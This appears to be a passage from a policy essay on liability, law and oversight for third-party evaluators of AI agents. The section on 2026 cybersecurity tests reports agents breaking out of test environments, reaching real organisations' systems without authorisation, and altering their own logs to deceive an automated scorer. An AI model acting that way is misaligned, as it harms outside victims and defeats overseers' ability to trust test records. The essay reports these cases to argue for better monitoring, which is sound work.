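The shop can sue under its contract if the evaluator failed to do what it promised, but contracts often limit how much the shop can recover. If the contract caps the evaluator's liability at its £20,000 fee, and a careless test leads to £300,000 in improper refunds, the shop may bear £280,000 of the loss unless a court refuses to enforce the cap.

The shop's insurer has no contract with the evaluator, so it would probably have to claim negligence. It would need to show that the evaluator owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable professional standard and caused the loss. The duty of care is a serious obstacle. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor that had relied on the accounts in a takeover. The auditors had prepared their report for the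 shareholders as a group and for a different purpose. Rules vary among American states, but many limit claims to people who the adviser knew would rely on the work.

An insurer can better protect itself by getting the evaluator's written agreement, before issuing a policy, that the insurer may rely on the report in deciding whether to issue it. The evaluator can then charge for the extra risk and buy its own insurance. A public certificate offers the insurer much less protection, particularly if it disclaims responsibility to third parties.

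A certifier's duties also affect its liability. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was overseeing its quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the implants or inspect business records, but had to act if it had evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for patients to claim damages to national law. If evaluators are expected to make surprise checks under an AI scheme, its rules should explicitly require them.

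An incorrect evaluation does not by itself prove negligence, because even a careful test can give a wrong result by chance. Making evaluators pay whenever an agent performs worse than expected would be unfair and would drive small evaluators out of business. It makes more sense to hold them liable for ignoring the test plan, hiding runs or leaving a known fault uncorrected. The run logs would help a court determine whether an error was due to chance or negligence.

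Evaluators also face legal risks from the companies they criticise. Speakers at the 2024 workshop called for "safe harbours", legal protections for outside researchers who test AI systems. Such protection should not cover an evaluator that sells false certificates. Koivula and Tlaie focus instead on developers' liability. They expect that clear rules on who pays for harm, and lower insurance premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments, would give developers a reason to want rigorous evaluations.

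### When the test itself does harm

An evaluation can also harm people who have no part in it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations or people outside the test. OpenAI was testing its own models, Anthropic was using test environments built by an outside company, Irregular, and the institute was evaluating other companies' models.

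| Tests | Start of the harmful activity | Detection by the tester | Approximate delay | First public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 July (main attack) | Alert on 19 July; cause found on 20 July | 11 days to the alert | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April (earliest) | 24 July | Up to three months | Anthropic on 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Seven months | Anthropic on 9 September |
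| AI Security Institute | 25 July | 28 July | Three days | The institute on 4 August |

OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes a slow response. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before anyone knew who was responsible, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It later admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems before the two companies' teams connected.

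Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 past test runs for similar behaviour and found six in which agents had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The agents had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day the review began and notified Irregular and the three organisations four days later. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

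According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's own review missed a fourth incident, which it found only when gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator that was going to examine the case. Anthropic had kept the evidence of this January incident for about seven months without anyone recognising it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

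The UK institute, AISI, reacted fastest. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. Nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5, which the institute had run 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its normal practice in cyber tests but no longer is. Its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, states that the attempts failed and caused no harm that the institute knew of.

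### Unwatched tests and unreliable logs

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the technical causes differed. OpenAI's agents escaped, Anthropic's had a connection by accident, and the UK institute's had one on purpose. Martin argues that the common failure was a lack of monitoring, and the dates support his argument. Investigators could reconstruct what happened from a complete log, but the log did not protect anyone while the test was running.

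After the incident, the UK institute scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour and began building real-time monitoring, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In October, AISI (2026) described extensive work since the incident on isolating and monitoring its tests.

In the OpenAI case, METR and the research group Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents had made a large effort to alter the logs of their own actions so that the automatic scorer would accept their answers. If an agent can edit its log before the evaluator hashes it, an append-only record could be intact and still contain a false entry. The evaluator should therefore record tool calls and network traffic on a separate system that the agent cannot reach, and compare those records with the agent's log.

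Outside investigators improved the public account of what happened. OpenAI first said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded from the records that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. A company that believed the first explanation might have protected its answer keys better but left the scorer exposed.

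In their outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that they spent six days at OpenAI and covered events from 26 June to 13 July. That period ended before OpenAI's alert, so readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of how it detected and responded to the incident. The investigators disclosed how they handled redactions, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

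All three organisations reported their incidents publicly, but a less open evaluator might have kept quiet. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would not have closed this gap. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require developers to report certain serious events only if they happened outside structured testing. An exception makes sense for bad behaviour that stays inside a sealed test, since the test is meant to find it, but not once the agent reaches a real company.

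The victims of such an incident have no contract with the evaluator and never relied on its report, so *Caparo* does not settle their claims. They would have to prove carelessness and a loss the law allows them to recover, and might not know whether to sue the developer, the evaluator or the company that built the test environment. The contract for a dangerous test should state who checks the isolation before the first run, who watches the network, who can stop the test, and who compensates outsiders for any harm.

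## What do laws and government agreements require?

AIUC-1 and the other private schemes bind only the companies that choose to join them. Governments can require an evaluation, or at least make companies disclose whether one took place. But none of the laws and agreements in this table would require an outsider to test an ordinary commercial agent such as the refund agent. They cover particular uses, such as hiring, or the largest AI developers. The table is current as of early December 2026.

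| Instrument | Status | Who faces evaluation, and by whom | Records | Publication | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems, by their own provider or a notified body | Test logs and other technical documents for ten years; operating logs for at least six months | An entry in an EU database for most listed uses | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
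| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | In force; the Code of Practice is voluntary | The developer and, under the Code, usually an outside evaluator | Ten years under the Code | Summaries under the Code, where they help to reduce risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No compulsory outside evaluation | Unredacted documents for five years | A safety framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
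| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No compulsory outside evaluation | Similar to California | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California's SB 813 | Proposal | Developers that volunteer, by private bodies with state approval | Ten years in the 2025 text | An annual report from each body | Loss of the certificate or of state approval |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies' controls, by an external auditor or evaluator | None stated | None stated | None |
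| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force; enforcement began in July 2023 | Automated hiring tools, by an independent auditor | No stated period for the auditor's evidence | A summary of the results, until six months after the tool's last use | $1,500 per violation |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or policing. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The refund agent falls into neither group, but an agent the shop used to screen job applicants would be high-risk.

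The main duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect six days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

A system already on the market by then needs no assessment until its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early. For an agent whose model changes every few months, the exemption may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change, which the amendment does not settle.

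Even when the duties start, most listed systems will not need an outside assessor. The hiring agent's provider would carry out its own conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require a notified body, an independent certifier designated by a national authority. A biometric provider can still assess itself if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards.

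Manufacturers follow the procedure in the safety laws that cover their products. The amendment clarifies that they do not have to choose an outside assessment just because a product contains high-risk AI.

The EU has also tried to prevent a shortage of notified bodies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a certifier can now apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law. Some certifiers already designated under product laws can also assess high-risk AI while they wait for their AI designation. This concession lasts for 18 months, and they must apply by 28 January 2028. The deadline is about six months before the product rules start, so much will depend on how quickly national authorities process the applications.

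The European Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment before release, the Commission is responsible for it. The Commission could then approve an agent and later have to investigate whether its own approval was a mistake.

### What a notified body can see, and what it risks

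A notified body gets much better access than most evaluators of AI agents. The provider must give it full access to the training and test data. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can also ask for the trained model, including its parameters, if other reasonable means have failed.

The body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and it may not sell consulting services that could compromise its judgement. AEF-1 does not expressly forbid ties to competitors.

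The Act also makes it harder for providers to look for a lenient certifier. A provider has to declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies have to tell one another about certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw, so if one body refuses to certify a face-recognition system, the next one the provider applies to should know.

A notified body that breaks its main duties can face the same maximum fine as a provider. Private schemes can usually only withdraw an evaluator's approval.

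The provider still chooses and pays the notified body, as the factories did in Gujarat. After the body issues a certificate, it must carry out periodic audits, but it decides whether to run further tests during them. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body when it oversaw the manufacturer of the faulty breast implants, so designation alone does not ensure that anyone examines the product.

### Records, changes and access

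The provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. This includes test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. But the provider must keep logs of the system in use for at least six months, or longer if another law requires it.

Suppose the hiring agent rejects someone in January 2028, and the applicant complains in September. The provider should still have its pre-release test logs, but the log of the rejection may have been deleted without anyone breaking the Act. Without that log, an investigator could establish how the agent behaved in general but not how it handled this application.

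Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. The Commission has to write the form and could still require full test logs. Neither the ten-year retention duty nor the six-month one requires append-only storage or an outside witness.

The Act also partly defines when a changed agent counts as a different one. It requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

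If the provider of the hiring agent plans to move to newer versions of the same model and documents how it will test each one, those updates would not require a new assessment. Letting the agent search applicants' social media accounts would probably require one if the original assessment did not cover it.

This is a sensible rule for planned changes, but a model supplier can make an unplanned change that the provider does not notice. If a notified body issues a certificate, it can last up to four years for a listed use and five for a product. An agent's configuration could change many times in that period, so the certificate's value would depend on the provider reporting the changes that matter.

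The 2026 amendment helps where two companies control access to different parts of an agent. Suppose a recruitment firm turns a general office agent into a hiring tool, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The office agent's maker must then supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give the firm targeted access for testing. The maker can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. Many makers will probably do this because it takes only one sentence in the terms of use.

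### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them using up-to-date methods, and carry out and document adversarial tests. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

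Developers that sign the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, commit to using an outside evaluator before release. Signing is voluntary, and the Act itself does not require an outside evaluator. Most leading developers signed, but Meta refused.

Under Appendix 3 of the Code, signatories test the model themselves and also arrange for independent evaluators to test it. An evaluator must have expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already shown to be safe enough. It can also do so if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

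The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few specialist evaluators. It covers a developer that searches honestly and finds no one, but a developer might also find no one because it offered poor terms or a very short test.

Appendix 3 sets three standards for the tests themselves:

- Internal validity means that the result is true of the test setting and does not come from a fault in the method. The do-nothing agent that scored 38% on airline tasks fails this standard.
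- External validity means that the result tells the evaluator something about behaviour outside the test. A refund test with only polite customers would be weak here.
- Reproducibility means that someone else can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The Code also requires developers to draw out the model's full abilities, for example by using tools and scaffolds as good as those a malicious user could plausibly build. These are the right standards, but the Code leaves the evaluator to decide how to meet them. It does not specify how many runs to do, what log format to use or how to prove that no runs are missing.

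Signatories document their evaluations in a report to the AI Office, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. They also include any reports from outside evaluators, where confidentiality allows, and explain why they chose those evaluators or why they had none. They keep the documentation for at least ten years. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office may be the only outsider that could try to reproduce a result.

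Signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against researchers who test a model after its release, if the researchers act responsibly and follow the developer's disclosure policy. That policy may not normally delay publication by more than 30 working days, unless publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

The Commission can fine a signatory that breaks the Code only if it finds a breach of the Act. The European Union's July amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that signing one does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

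### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. Before they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved.

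A developer could lawfully answer "not at all". The duty is still useful because customers and journalists can compare the answers, and because a developer that gives a misleading one may face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

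An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill in September 2025. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also required audits. Both attempts suggest that lawmakers find it much easier to agree on disclosing audits than on requiring them.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers bring it close to California's law, and the rewritten Act appears to have lost the replication rule. That is a pity, because the rule dealt directly with the evaluator's evidence without requiring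 anyone to publish a dangerous test.

The rewritten Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Both states use computing power to decide which models to cover. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with fewer operations could fall outside both laws.

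### Private verifiers with state approval

SB 813, a California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed a middle course between disclosure and compulsory audits. Its 2025 version would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers against them. Supporters of such schemes now usually call these bodies independent verification organisations.

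Certification would have been voluntary, but early versions of the bill gave developers a strong reason to seek it. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the certificate would have helped the developer show that it had taken reasonable care. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a verifier that lost its independence or failed to enforce its own standards.

The bill's supporters argue that private bodies can update technical standards faster than a legislature can. This is plausible, since AIUC revises its standard every quarter, while the EU has had to postpone its rules for lack of standards. But developers would choose among competing verifiers, and a lenient verifier's certificate would give them the same legal protection as a strict one's. A certificate that the developer had bought would then make it harder for an injured person to win a case.

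A state could reduce this danger by assigning verifiers at random and paying for back-checks. It could also deny the legal benefit to any developer whose verifier cannot produce complete run logs, which would give verifiers a commercial reason to keep good records.

### The White House accord

The federal government has no comparable law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising the industry's self-regulation.

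Each company promised four layers of checks, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

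The outsider's task is therefore to audit the company's controls. A favourable report would not mean that a model or agent had passed a test. The accord also covers only the companies that signed it, which do not include Amazon or Microsoft.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. According to the accord's text, laws might follow. A company that falsely told customers it had met the accord could perhaps face a claim for deceptive business practices, but it could openly abandon the promise without a penalty.

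The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies met officials and agreed on five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
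| Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board's independent committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is an awkward order. The companies will also write those standards themselves, so an auditor could find that every control met the company's standard without judging whether the standard was adequate.

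The new wording also changes the auditor's job. The accord calls for assessing whether the controls work. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring could mean continuous access to models in training, while an audit of controls might take a few weeks of interviews and document checks. A company could cite either text to justify the arrangement it prefers.

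Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December 2026 and receive the report in 2029 without missing any deadline set so far. The texts also do not set qualifications for auditors or a test of independence, the omission that Desai criticised in November. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that the "critical areas" the controls must monitor still lack a full definition, although the accord had named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples.

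The companies declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the reports go to the board, and neither the accord nor the December statement requires a company to publish them, name its auditor or keep the evidence for any length of time. Customers would have to take the company's word that the audit had happened and gone well.

### What happened when New York City required audits

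New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten working days before using it.

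The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 120 of 400 men (30%) and 72 of 300 women (24%), the women's ratio is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it might face a claim under discrimination law. The audit's effect therefore depends largely on people seeing the result.

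In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer whose recruiters glance at each recommendation might conclude that it needs no audit. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

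The city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, could have investigated, but it relied mainly on complaints. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work and reported in December 2025 that it had received only two complaints about these tools. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right department.

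The department examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these might turn out to be lawful, since the auditors' findings were not legal rulings. But a few close judgements can't explain so large a gap, which suggests that the department lacked either the technical skill or the will to look closely.

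The penalties were probably not the main weakness. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe up to $374,000. With a one-in-ten chance of an effective inspection, its expected fine would be up to $37,400, which might well exceed the price of an audit. With almost no chance of an inspection, even a much larger fine would have little effect.

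A disclosure law therefore needs to require a statement even from companies that have nothing to disclose. New York City could require every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses an automated hiring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, to explain briefly why. An inspector could then check a random sample of the denials. Under the EU's version of this rule, a provider whose system serves a use listed as high-risk, but who considers the system exempt from the high-risk rules, has to document its reasons and register the system. The July 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty.

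California similarly requires a large developer to answer a question about outside evaluators for each new model, even if it used none. But California, like New York City, has each company publish on its own website. A central register would have saved the 155 students most of their work, and would also preserve reports that companies later replace or remove.

The Comptroller's findings are also evidence against relying on complaints. Customers of an AI agent will rarely know that an audit was missing or badly done, so the overseer has to select cases itself and employ people who can read the evidence. New York City's public summary gives the selection rates and impact ratios, but another auditor would need the underlying data to discover a mistake.

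The six signatories of the White House accord could act on these lessons without waiting for Congress. By 31 January 2027, each could publish its auditor's name, the controls the audit will cover, the criteria, and the date by which the auditor will report. The public could see from a blank entry that a company had not hired an auditor by then.
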